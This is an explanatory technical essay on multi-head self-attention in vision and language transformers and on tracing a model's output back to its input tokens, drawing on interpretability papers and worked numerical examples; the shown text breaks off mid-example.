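# Multi-Head Self-Attention and the Problem of Tracing a Transformer's Output to Its Input Tokens

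## What does it mean to trace an output to input tokens, and what do attention heads do?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors and revises them layer by layer. At each layer, every position in the sequence can draw information from the other positions through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it has since become standard in language models and common in image classifiers. People who rely on such a model often want to know which words of a prompt, or which part of an X-ray, led to its output. Attention produces explicit numbers for how much each position draws on every other, so it seems a natural place to look. But a transformer computes many sets of these numbers in parallel, in units called attention heads, and many researchers think this makes the answer hard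 to recover. Whether they are right depends on what a head does and on what counts as tracing an output to its input.

### One image through a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. The smallest of their vision transformers (ViTs), ViT-Base, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and about 86 million parameters.

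Suppose the input is a photograph of a beagle on a beach, 224 pixels on each side. The model cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. These vectors are the tokens that make up the input sequence. Every vector passed between layers also has 768 numbers, and this length is called the model's width. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token to mark where its patch came from in the image. It also places a CLS token (short for "classification"), which starts out the same for every image, at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

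From here on, each of the 197 positions has a vector that every layer adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. First, the attention block reads the vectors at all positions, computes an update for each position and adds it. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, expands each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to 768 and adds it. The MLP processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

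Before each block, the model applies layer normalisation. This subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The division depends on the whole vector, which complicates some methods of tracing.

After the twelfth layer the model takes the final CLS vector, normalises it once more, and passes it to a linear classifier that gives one score per class. If "beagle" has the highest score, that is the prediction. The classifier does not use the final vectors at the 196 patch positions, so any information about the dog's ears that affects the prediction must have reached the CLS position through attention in one or more of the layers.

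A GPT-type language model has nearly the same architecture. Its tokens are pieces of text, and it has no CLS token. It produces scores for the next token at every position, so one usually reads the output for a given prompt at the last position. It also has a mask that lets each position attend to itself and earlier positions but not later ones. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting the forbidden matching scores to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding attention weights zero. Patches in a vision transformer have no such order, and every position can attend to every other from the first layer on.

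### Inside one head

Each attention head $h$ in a layer has three learned matrices of size 768 by 64. It uses them to compute three shorter vectors from the normalised vector $x_j$ at each position $j$: a query $q_j = x_j W_Q^h$, a key $k_j = x_j W_K^h$ and a value $v_j = x_j W_V^h$. The head uses the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ to compute how strongly $i$ draws on the value at $j$.

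To decide, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and applies the softmax function:

$$a_h(i,j) = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / 8)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / 8)}$$

The softmax turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The dot products are divided first because they tend to be large for long vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that with large scores, training would barely change the softmax's output.

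The attention weight $a_h(i,j)$ is the share of head $h$'s attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. When people say that a head "looks at" a patch, they mean that this weight is large. A head's attention map for an image is the table of all these weights, with 197 rows and 197 columns. ViT-Base produces 144 such maps per image, or about 5.6 million attention weights, which is too many for a person to read one by one.

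At each position $i$, the head then averages all the value vectors, weighted by $a_h(i,j)$, to get a vector of 64 numbers. The layer's twelve heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their results end to end (concatenation), which brings the length back to 768, and multiplies the joined vector by another learned matrix, the output matrix $W_O$. The attention block adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$.

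The output matrix has 768 rows, and the first 64 of them only ever multiply the result of the first head, the next 64 that of the second, and so on. So one can cut $W_O$ into twelve blocks and give each head its own, $W_O^h$. With this block it is possible to write down what a single head adds at position $i$ because of a single position $j$:

$$c_h(i,j) = a_h(i,j)\; x_j W_V^h W_O^h$$

This vector is the head contribution. The formula leaves out bias terms, which are constants that trained layers also add. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) writes the attention block of a vision transformer as a sum of terms of this kind. The formula has two factors, the attention weight and the product $W_V^h W_O^h$. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention map as a router that determines whether information flows from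 one token to another, such as from a patch showing an apple to the CLS token. The product $W_V^h W_O^h$ determines what information flows. For example, the head might take information about redness from the apple patch and add it to the CLS vector. An attention weight alone therefore doesn't measure a patch's contribution, because a head can put most of its weight on a patch and still move very little if the value it picks up there is close to zero after multiplication by the output matrix.

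### Why a layer has several heads

A single head gives each position one weighted average. If the CLS position needs the shape of an ear from one corner of the image and the texture of sand from another, the head has to blend them using one set of weights. Because the weights sum to 1, more weight on the ear means less on the sand. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for using several heads, which let the model attend to different places in "different representation subspaces" at once. With one head, they wrote, "averaging inhibits this."

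"Attention Is All You Need" also compared English-to-German translation models with different numbers of heads, holding the amount of computation constant. A model with one head per layer scored 24.9 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human reference translations). The score was 25.8 with 8 or 16 heads and 25.4 with 32. So several heads help, though by less than a point, and past some number the heads become too small to work well. The extra heads add almost no computation, because each works with proportionally shorter vectors.

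Different heads in trained vision transformers do attend to different places. Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed, for each head, the average distance in the image between a position and the patches it attends to. In the lowest layers, some heads already spread their attention over most of the image while others attended mostly to nearby patches. The distances grew with depth.

The part about subspaces is less secure. *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019) tested how much of a position's vector survives in one head's value vector, using models trained on mathematics problems. It reports that a simple fitted map could rebuild nearly all of the original vector from that one value vector, so in those models a head was not confined to a slice of the information at the position it attended to. The test covered the last layer of the encoder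 (the half of the model that reads the problem), so it would be rash to generalise. But the result counts against the idea that each head can carry only one kind of information, such as colour or shape.

### Three questions about one output

An attribution is a set of scores that divides responsibility for an output among several things. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort attribution methods by what they score. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as pixels or text tokens. Component attribution scores parts of the model, such as neurons or attention heads. A third kind scores training examples and is not relevant to tracing within a single run. Below, "attribution" alone means a set of scores for how much each input token contributed to a chosen output.

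In the beagle example, we can ask which patches raised the "beagle" score and, separately, which heads carried the information from those patches to the CLS position. We could answer the first question by covering patches one at a time and measuring the score, without examining the model's internals. Finding that the prediction fails when a certain head is removed does not by itself show which part of the photograph that head was drawing on.

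A head attends to the ear because the query at the CLS position matches the key at the ear patch, and beyond the first layer both depend on what earlier layers added at those positions. Elhage and colleagues separate this matching from the movement of information with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights held fixed, whatever the tokens are. In the small attention-only models they studied, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so each token's share can be read off. This method takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

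Freezing the attention weights can hide much of an input's effect. Suppose the patches of sand add almost nothing to the CLS vector themselves, but an early layer uses them to shift the CLS query, and the shifted query makes a later head attend to the ear. Covering the sand makes the head attend elsewhere and lowers the "beagle" score, so by this test the sand contributed. Freezing the attention weights and adding up what each patch delivered gives the sand almost no credit. Both results are correct, but the first measures the effect of removing the sand, while the second measures what the sand added directly under fixed attention. Many disagreements about whether transformers are traceable come from this difference, which does not depend on the number of heads.

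A token is a piece of the input, and a position is a place in the sequence. In the first layer, the vector at the ear patch's position describes the ear patch, but in later layers it also holds information from other patches. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on a medical image classifier, warns that an influential position in the last layer therefore need not point to the image region that supplied the evidence. Laying the final 196 vectors back out on the grid and reading them as a picture can mislead for the same reason. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses that layout to apply methods built for convolutional networks, an older family of image models whose features stay more closely tied to places in the image.

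### The claim that heads make models opaque

Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced multi-head attention, suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and published attention maps in which the patterns of single heads appeared to reflect the grammar of a sentence.

Much of the later literature assumes the opposite. Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, write that the "intricate multi-head attention mechanism" of the vision transformer makes the model hard to interpret, "as the underlying prediction process remains opaque." They object that existing methods treat all heads alike even though heads differ in importance, and their method tries to correct this by weighting the heads before combining their maps. *There is More to Attention* (2025) likewise calls vision transformers hard to interpret "because of the many attention heads and layers", without separating these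 two possible causes.

*Central Dogma Transformer* (2026) describes a model of gene regulation with eight attention heads per layer. Some heads concentrated on particular stretches of DNA and others spread their attention over the whole window, so the attention maps gave no single account of which inputs the model used. For one gene, however, gradients of the output pointed to the same DNA site in every analysis. This consistency does not prove that the site was the right one, but it suggests that other methods may be able to identify which inputs mattered when the heads' maps disagree.

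*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) makes a criticism that sounds similar but does not depend on the number of heads. It examines explanations built from gradients, which score each input by how sensitive the output is to it, and finds them unreliable for transformers: "We identify Attention Heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons". The paper's standard is conservation, which requires the scores of all inputs to add up to the output being explained. An attention head can violate conservation because its attention weights are themselves computed from the tokens they weight. The paper derives this for a single head, so a transformer with one head per layer would have the same defect. The failure was especially severe in layer normalisation, which contains no heads. The proposed remedy treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants and leaves the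 number of heads unchanged.

Other authors blame the mixing of information between positions. Jeanneret and colleagues call self-attention a main obstacle because it "mixes visual information across the whole image in a complex way", and *SAP-ViT* attributes the difficulty to the way the CLS token gathers information from all positions and the way this mixing repeats across layers. For language models, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises another difficulty: attention layers can spread one computation over several heads, so that no single head is the right unit to study. This difficulty does depend on having more than one head, but it mainly affects identifying which parts of the model produced the output, and much less identifying which tokens mattered.

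These explanations lead to different predictions. If the number of heads makes tracing hard, a layer with twelve heads should be hard to trace even in isolation, and a deep model with one head per layer should be easy. If the cause is repeated mixing, or attention weights that depend on the input, reducing each layer to one head would make tracing only a little easier.

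## Do parallel heads hide a token's contribution within a single layer?

Algebra can settle whether twelve heads make a single layer hard to trace. Concatenation looks like the most damaging step because the output matrix then mixes the numbers from all twelve heads. It may then seem impossible to separate the ear patch's contribution from the sand's.

### From concatenation to a sum

A small example shows why this mixing doesn't hide each head's contribution. Suppose one head outputs the single number 3, the other outputs 5, and the output matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 4). Multiplying the joined vector (3, 5) by this matrix gives (3, 26). Multiplying each head's number by its own row and adding the results gives the same vector, since (3, 6) + (0, 20) = (3, 26).

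The full-size case works the same way. Let $r_h(i)$ be the 64 numbers that head $h$ produces at position $i$. Since each head has its own block of the output matrix,

$$[\,r_1(i), \dots, r_{12}(i)\,]\;W_O = \sum_h r_h(i)\,W_O^h$$

Each $r_h(i)$ is itself a weighted sum of values, one per position: $r_h(i) = \sum_j a_h(i,j)\,x_j W_V^h$. Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so $W_O^h$ can move inside, and every term becomes a head contribution:

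$$\sum_h \sum_j a_h(i,j)\,x_j W_V^h W_O^h = \sum_h \sum_j c_h(i,j)$$

The order of a finite sum makes no difference. Adding over heads first gives one vector per position:

$$\sum_j C(i,j), \qquad C(i,j) = \sum_h c_h(i,j)$$

In ViT-Base, the attention block's update to the CLS vector is therefore a sum of 12 × 197 = 2,364 contributions, one for each head and token, which can be grouped into 197 totals, one per token. A thirteenth head would add a term to each total without changing the number of totals. The bias terms don't affect this split because each head's attention weights sum to 1, so its value bias adds the same vector wherever the head attends.

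Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote a single head as a weighted sum of transformed vectors in this way and extended the analysis to all the heads of a layer. Elhage and colleagues showed how to rewrite the concatenation as a sum over heads, and noted that people usually describe the operation as concatenation because one large matrix multiplication is more efficient. Jeanneret and colleagues derived the split for vision transformers to address the concern that concatenation mixes the tokens, and concluded that it holds "regardless of the number of heads".

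### What the split assumes

One condition is that attention is frozen, so a patch's total $C(i,j)$ leaves out any influence the patch had on the attention weights. A patch has some influence on them even in the first layer, because its key helps determine the share of attention that every other patch receives.

The other condition is that the vector at each position still describes only its own token. Jeanneret and colleagues call such a vector local, meaning that the model produced it from a single patch alone. This holds in the first layer of a vision transformer, because each patch vector comes from its own pixels and position embedding, and layer normalisation handles each position separately. The total for the ear position in that layer is therefore the contribution of the ear patch. In later layers the sum is just as exact, but it divides the update among positions, whose vectors may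 hold information from many patches.

The split also holds only within the attention block. The MLP that follows applies a nonlinear function to the sum, which creates effects that can't be attributed to any single patch. Jeanneret and colleagues identify attention and the MLP as sources of mixing, and they designed the Hindered Transformer to avoid both.

Attribution methods outside attention also depend on conditions like these. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction into one number per input feature, and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, as the example of the patches of sand did earlier.

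### Two heads and two patches

A head contribution's score for "beagle" is its dot product with the linear classifier's 768-number vector for that class. The score measures how far the contribution moves the CLS vector towards "beagle". It leaves out the final normalisation and the effects of later layers, but it is enough to show how the heads add up.

Suppose a layer has two heads and the image has two patches, A and B. Each value is multiplied by the output matrix, and its worth in the table is the dot product of the result with the "beagle" vector.

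| Head | Patch | Attention weight | Worth of the value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 1 | B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | A | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| 2 | B | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.40 |

Nearly the whole effect on the "beagle" score comes from patch B, but averaging the two heads' attention weights makes A appear to matter more (0.6 for A and 0.4 for B). Adding up each patch's contributions from the two heads gives 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03 for A and 0.10 + 1.40 = 1.50 for B.

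Part of the error comes from ignoring the values. Head 1 puts nine times as much weight on A as on B, but B's value is five times as large, so A contributes only 0.18 to that head's output, compared with 0.10 from B. Ignoring the values would mislead a reader of attention maps even if the layer had only one head.

The rest comes from cancellation between heads. Patch A raises the "beagle" score through head 1 and lowers it by nearly as much through head 2. Attention weights are never negative, so both effects appear as support in the averaged map. This cancellation needs at least two heads, so parallel heads do make attention maps more misleading here. They don't make the contribution any harder to compute, because adding the signed effects gives the net contribution. The cancellation is also specific to "beagle". The same two vectors might reinforce each other along the direction for another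 breed, so each output needs its own set of scores.

The example also shows how much frozen attention can leave out. If the model could not attend to A, the softmax would shift A's share of attention to B. Head 1 would then contribute 1.0 and head 2 2.0, for a total of 3.0 instead of 1.53. Patch A contributes +0.03 directly, but its presence lowers the score by 1.47 because it takes attention that would otherwise go to B. With head 1 alone, removing A also raises the total, from 0.28 to 1.0.

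Kobayashi and colleagues measured how far values and weights diverge in BERT, a trained language model whose base version also has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT puts a separator token at the end of each paragraph, and its heads often give that token very large weights, but the transformed values at these tokens were short vectors. Across heads and passages, the attention weight on a separator and the length of its transformed value had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two tended to offset each other. This fits an earlier finding that changing the weights on separators did not affect BERT's predictions.

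For tokens other than separators, CLS tokens, commas and periods, the correlation was only −0.06. Within a head, the length of the transformed values typically varied by about 22 percent around its average. So the error from ignoring values is severe for separators and probably smaller for ordinary words. But a value's effect also depends on its direction, which length does not measure. In the example, patch A's value in head 2 is misleading because it points away from "beagle".

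### Same attention map, different effect

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies retrieval heads, which a language model uses to fetch information from its prompt. Several existing methods find these heads by computing different weighted sums of the attention each head gives to the relevant passage. Gema and colleagues prove that these methods give the same score to two heads with identical attention maps but different output matrices. The same reasoning applies to any score computed from attention weights alone, because such a score leaves out the output matrices, which are the only difference between the two heads.

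In one example, the model must work out the answer "Yuki" from a passage about the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing in the direction of "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of only 0.08 and adds 1.3 in that direction. Ranking the heads by attention weight would therefore put the first above the second, even though the second contributes more to the answer.

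Their own score, LOCOS, takes the dot product of each head contribution with the output direction of the correct answer, as in the example of patches A and B, then compares positions inside the relevant passage with those outside it. To test the ranking, they disabled the top heads in six language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by replacing each head's query with a fixed average that didn't depend on the prompt. They evaluated the models' answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads chosen by LOCOS lowered ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling 50 chosen by the strongest earlier method lowered it to 0.292.

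That method differs from LOCOS in more than its use of attention weights, so a fairer comparison is a variant of LOCOS that uses attention weights in place of contributions. Disabling the variant's top 50 heads left 0.148 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B, the variant left 0.346 and LOCOS left 0.077. The two versions did about equally well in two other models, but the variant did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads left 0.118 with the variant and 0.369 with LOCOS.

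LOCOS measures each contribution as though later layers did not change it, which might explain the reversal. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for this but resolved only part of the discrepancy. The proof therefore shows that attention weights can miss real differences between heads, but whether they do worse in practice depends on the model.

### Many sets of weights, one output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, raised a separate objection to interpreting attention weights that does depend on how a layer divides its width among heads. They call a head's weights identifiable if only one set of weights could have produced the head's output from its values. For long inputs, infinitely many sets of weights could have produced the same output.

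Suppose a head's values are single numbers, and three patches have values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an output of 2.0, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Later layers receive only the output, so their behavior can't depend on which set of weights the head used. But the patches contribute 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 under the first set, and 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6 under the second.

In ViT-Base, each head has 197 value vectors of 64 numbers. At most 64 of these vectors can be linearly independent, so there are at least 197 − 64 = 133 independent ways to shift the attention weights at one position without changing the head's output there. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes at most one of these, leaving at least 132. The weights must also stay positive, and a small enough shift keeps them positive because the softmax makes every weight greater than zero.

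A single head of width 768 need not have this freedom to change its attention weights without changing its output, because 197 value vectors can all be linearly independent in 768 dimensions. If a layer divides a width of 768 evenly among its heads, the freedom becomes unavoidable at four heads, where each value vector has 192 numbers and the weights can shift in at least 4 independent ways. At twelve heads, they can shift in at least 132. Adding heads therefore does make the weights less determined by each head's output.

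Brunner and colleagues removed the part of BERT's attention weights that cannot affect a head's output and called the remainder effective attention. It was identical to the ordinary weights for passages shorter than 64 tokens, but beyond that length the correlation between the two fell as passages grew longer. The peak of attention to separators in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the short value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there. Effective attention is harder to read as a set of shares, though, because some entries can be negative.

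The objection does not prevent tracing, because the weights do not have to be inferred from the output. The model computes them, and anyone who can run the model can record them. Other weights could have produced the same output, but the head contributions use the recorded weights and add up to the output exactly. Brunner and colleagues do rule out the stronger reading, that a weight of 0.3 means the output required a weight of 0.3.

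Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues replied in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) that a head could never produce many of the alternative weights. If each query and key has 64 numbers, the table of their matching scores has a rank of at most 64, meaning at most 64 of its rows are linearly independent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews, sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 alternative attention maps for each by the method of Brunner and colleagues. The head could not produce any of these maps, because each required a table of higher rank than the head can produce. Random samples cannot rule out other alternatives that the head could produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude that the weights are prone to being non-unique.

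They also tested a variant that removes most of the freedom while keeping eight heads. Each head's value vectors have 512 numbers, the full width of the model, and the layer adds the heads' outputs instead of joining them. The weights stayed identifiable for inputs of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of 64 numbers, the variant was more accurate than the standard one-layer encoder on all ten text classification datasets, such as 0.877 against 0.803 on film reviews, although its larger number of parameters may account for some of this. The freedom thus comes from narrow value vectors. Parallel heads usually have them because dividing the width reduces computation, but they can also work with full-width ones.

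### The dispute over attention as explanation

Papers on transformers, including those by Bhardwaj and colleagues and by Gema and colleagues, often cite an earlier dispute over whether attention explains a model's output. The dispute began with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Most of its results come from models with a single attention step on top of a recurrent network, which reads text word by word in both directions. Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention weight with the effect of deleting the word, and with a gradient computed with attention held fixed. On film reviews, the rank correlations averaged about 0.30 for deletion and 0.37 for gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement.

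Jain and Wallace also searched for very different attention weights that would leave a prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave essentially the same prediction. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so highlighting either one as the explanation would be misleading.

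Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them and constructs a new set of weights for every text. They instead trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while attending to different words. Bhardwaj and colleagues later raised a similar objection to the alternative attention weights of Brunner and colleagues.

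*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that this test severely limits the alternatives the second model can find by making it repeat the first model's mistakes. It adds that a large difference in attention might reflect another reasonable explanation of the same prediction. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the adversarial method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce different attention distributions. The evidence from trained adversaries therefore applies mainly to text classification.

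The dispute centred on recurrent models that computed one attention distribution per text, not on multi-head attention, so the number of heads cannot explain why attention was a poor guide in them. Jain and Wallace qualified their conclusion with "at least for RNN-based models".

One of Jain and Wallace's comparisons suggests a likelier cause. They also trained models that replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processed each word separately before the attention step. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from about 0.37 to 0.65 on film reviews and from about 0.1 to 0.65 on a set of newsgroup posts. Both kinds of model used the same kind of attention step, but the recurrent network had already mixed information from other words into each word's vector. The simpler models met the locality condition, which a vision transformer meets in its first layer and loses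 afterwards.

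## Why does tracing become harder when layers are stacked?

The exact split by token holds only in the first layer, because the first attention block writes other tokens' information into each position. If the ear position in the beagle photograph attends to some fur and to the sand in the first layer, then part of what a second-layer head moves from the ear position to the CLS position came from the sand. Even one head that spreads its attention over ten patches mixes their information at a single position.

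In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small transformer with six layers of eight heads each to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared this with the attention weights at the CLS position. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, −0.11 in the third, and 0.29 in the last. The results varied widely between sentences. Every layer had the same number of heads, so the number of heads can't explain the drop.

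### How far tokens mix in BERT

Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT-Base, using sentence pairs with an average of 58 tokens. They computed how strongly the vector at each position after each layer would respond to a small change in each input token. They then divided each token's effect by the total over all tokens to get shares that sum to 1.

A position's own token had a median share of 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth, and 10.7 percent after the last. An even split among 58 tokens would give each about 1.7 percent, so a token still counted for much more than average at its own position. In the first three layers, the position's own token was always the largest contributor. By the sixth layer, another token contributed more at 18 percent of positions, and in the last two layers, at 30 percent.

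Despite this mixing, Brunner and colleagues could usually tell which token a position had started with. They fitted a linear map from the final vectors back to the input vectors and picked the closest match within the same text, which was the right token 93 percent of the time. The original token can therefore be identified from a vector even when most of the vector's content comes from elsewhere, so recovering the token doesn't justify crediting it with everything the position contributes.

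The shares depend on the method. Brunner and colleagues compared the sizes of effects and ignored their signs, so effects that cancel each other out still count. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) included residual connections and layer normalisation in its analysis and found less mixing than earlier work had suggested. It also points to a reason why BERT would preserve its tokens. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words and correct replaced ones, but also to reproduce words that already fit. An image classifier doesn't have to reproduce its patches, so BERT's percentages may not carry over to vision transformers.

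The residual stream helps preserve tokens in both kinds of model because each layer adds to a vector instead of replacing it. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that without this bypass, the vectors at all positions in a network made only of attention layers converge extremely quickly to the same vector as depth increases, provided the size of the weights is bounded. When they removed the bypass from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models, the vectors also converged rapidly.

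### Where vision transformers mix

In vision transformers, the vector at each position tends to keep resembling the image patch at that position. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared vectors in the upper layers with the original image patches. In the large model ViT-H/14, vectors at interior positions were most similar to the patches at their own locations, even in the final block. Vectors at the edge of the image resembled many edge patches.

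Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues found the same for ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, except in its last layer (*What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, 2022). In one photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, a feature in the fifth layer was active at the gravel patches but not at the lizard. After the last layer, however, all positions appeared to hold roughly the same information. When the CLS classifier was applied to single patch positions without retraining, it was right for 75.75 percent of images on average, compared with 84.20 percent for the CLS vector.

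They present this as contradicting the earlier localisation results. Both could be true, since a vector might contain enough information to identify the class and still resemble its own patch more than any other. Either way, a patch position in the last layer of this model is a poor guide to which patch supplied the evidence.

In another test, Ghiasi and colleagues kept the CLS token out of the first eleven layers and inserted a fixed CLS vector, the same for every image, before the twelfth. The model still classified 78.61 percent of images correctly. So for most images, the CLS position can collect enough information for a correct classification in a single layer. That shortens the last part of the trace, but the patch vectors have already exchanged information for eleven layers by then.

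Some positions lose their local content earlier. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites a finding by Darcet and colleagues that large vision transformers can develop tokens with unusually long vectors, and that these tokens collect information about the whole image and represent their own location less faithfully. An attribution method that assumes such a token still represents its patch would highlight an area that may have little to do with the prediction.

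On at least one dataset, an image classifier can achieve most of its accuracy without this mixing. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) describes a small vision transformer, with 12 layers of 3 heads, trained on 100 classes of images. The model averages its patch vectors before classifying them, so it can run without attention. Each patch then effectively makes its own class prediction, and the patches of one image often favoured more than 50 different classes. Accuracy was still 69.2 percent, nine points below the normal model's 78.2 percent. Murphy also trained versions that penalised every head for the information it passed on, and found that accuracy rose and the patches' predictions converged as the penalty weakened.

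### Counting the routes

Stacking layers multiplies the routes by which a patch's information can reach the output. In each layer of ViT-Base, information can pass through one of 12 heads or bypass the attention block by staying in the residual stream. With 13 options in each of 12 layers, there are $13^{12}$ routes, or about 23 trillion. A 12-layer model with one head per layer has 2 options in each layer, and so only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ routes.

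Dong and colleagues derived this way of splitting a network of attention layers into routes. In a network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the number of routes that pass through exactly $l$ heads is

$$\binom{L}{l}H^l$$

For ViT-Base, that gives 144 routes through one head, 9,504 through two and about 8.9 trillion through twelve. More than three quarters of all routes pass through eleven or twelve heads.

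The counts of 4,096 and 23 trillion cover only sequences of heads and leave out the positions that information passes through. In a one-head model, a route traced back from the CLS position can go through the head to any of 197 positions at each layer, or take the bypass. This gives $198^{12}$ routes, or about $4 \times 10^{27}$. With twelve heads there are about $3 \times 10^{40}$. Both are too many to list, so multiple heads are not the only source of the difficulty.

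Many of these routes may matter very little. Dong and colleagues trained three small transformers, each with six layers of two or three heads, to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set. They ran sampled routes of a given length in isolation. Routes through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long routes did little better than guessing. Similarly, when Elhage and colleagues removed the routes through two heads from a two-layer language model without MLPs, the predictions changed only slightly. They suspect that such routes matter more in larger models. We can't infer from either result how a full-size vision transformer behaves.

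### Adding up the routes without listing them

Even if every route mattered, finding a token's total contribution wouldn't require listing them. To compute (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) × (5 + 6), we can add within each bracket and multiply 3 × 7 × 11 to get 231. Expanding the brackets instead gives eight products that add up to the same number. Matrix multiplication saves work in the same way when every step of the network is linear.

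A transformer isn't linear, but for a given image one can freeze the attention weights, replace the division in each layer normalisation by a fixed number, and treat each MLP as a fixed linear map. It is then possible to keep a separate account for each token. Let $m_t(i)$ be the part of the vector at position $i$ that came from token $t$. Before the first layer, $m_t(t)$ is the token's own vector, and $m_t(i)$ is zero everywhere else. Leaving out normalisation for readability, each attention block updates the accounts by

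$$m_t(i) \leftarrow m_t(i) + \sum_h \sum_j a_h(i,j)\, m_t(j)\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

The first term on the right is the bypass, and the double sum covers all the heads. The MLP's fixed map then applies to each account separately. At every layer, the accounts for all 197 tokens add up to the actual vector, apart from the bias terms, which don't belong to any token.

After twelve layers, the account of the sand patch at the CLS position is the sum over every route from the patch to that position. Calculating each account uses each of the 144 heads once. If we only want the tokens' shares of the "beagle" score, we can start from the score and apply the same linear maps in reverse, which gives all 197 shares in one pass. Adding heads makes each step a little longer but doesn't add steps.

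Listing routes is necessary only to find out which heads carried the information. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that dividing an attribution among head routes is computationally difficult because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two points. The paper avoids this problem by measuring recognisable features at every layer in between.

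Because the totals treat attention weights as fixed, they also omit each token's effect on those weights. This omission matters more with depth because earlier layers help determine where later heads attend. The language model that Elhage and colleagues studied relies on this dependence to repeat sequences. Suppose a text contains the name "Zorvik", split into the tokens "Zor" and "vik", and "Zor" appears again later. At the position of "vik", a first-layer head has recorded that the previous token was "Zor". A second-layer head at the new "Zor" uses this record to find "vik" and predict it as the next token. With attention frozen, "vik" gets the credit for the prediction and the first "Zor" gets little or none, even though the second-layer head would have attended elsewhere without it.

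### Two heads that write to one position

Adding up the routes gives the right total only if the calculation keeps track of the vectors. Attention rollout, Abnar and Zuidema's method, also sums over all routes by matrix multiplication, but it first averages the attention maps over the heads. Averaging loses the information about which head wrote what, which matters because a later layer may use one head's output but not another's.

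Suppose tokens A and B carry the numbers 4 and 6, and a middle position M has a vector with two entries, both initially zero. In the first layer, head 1 at M attends only to A and copies its number into the first entry, while head 2 attends only to B and copies its number into the second. The vector at M is now (4, 6). In the next layer, a single head at the CLS position gives M an attention weight of 1, but its value matrix reads only the first entry, so the CLS position receives 4.

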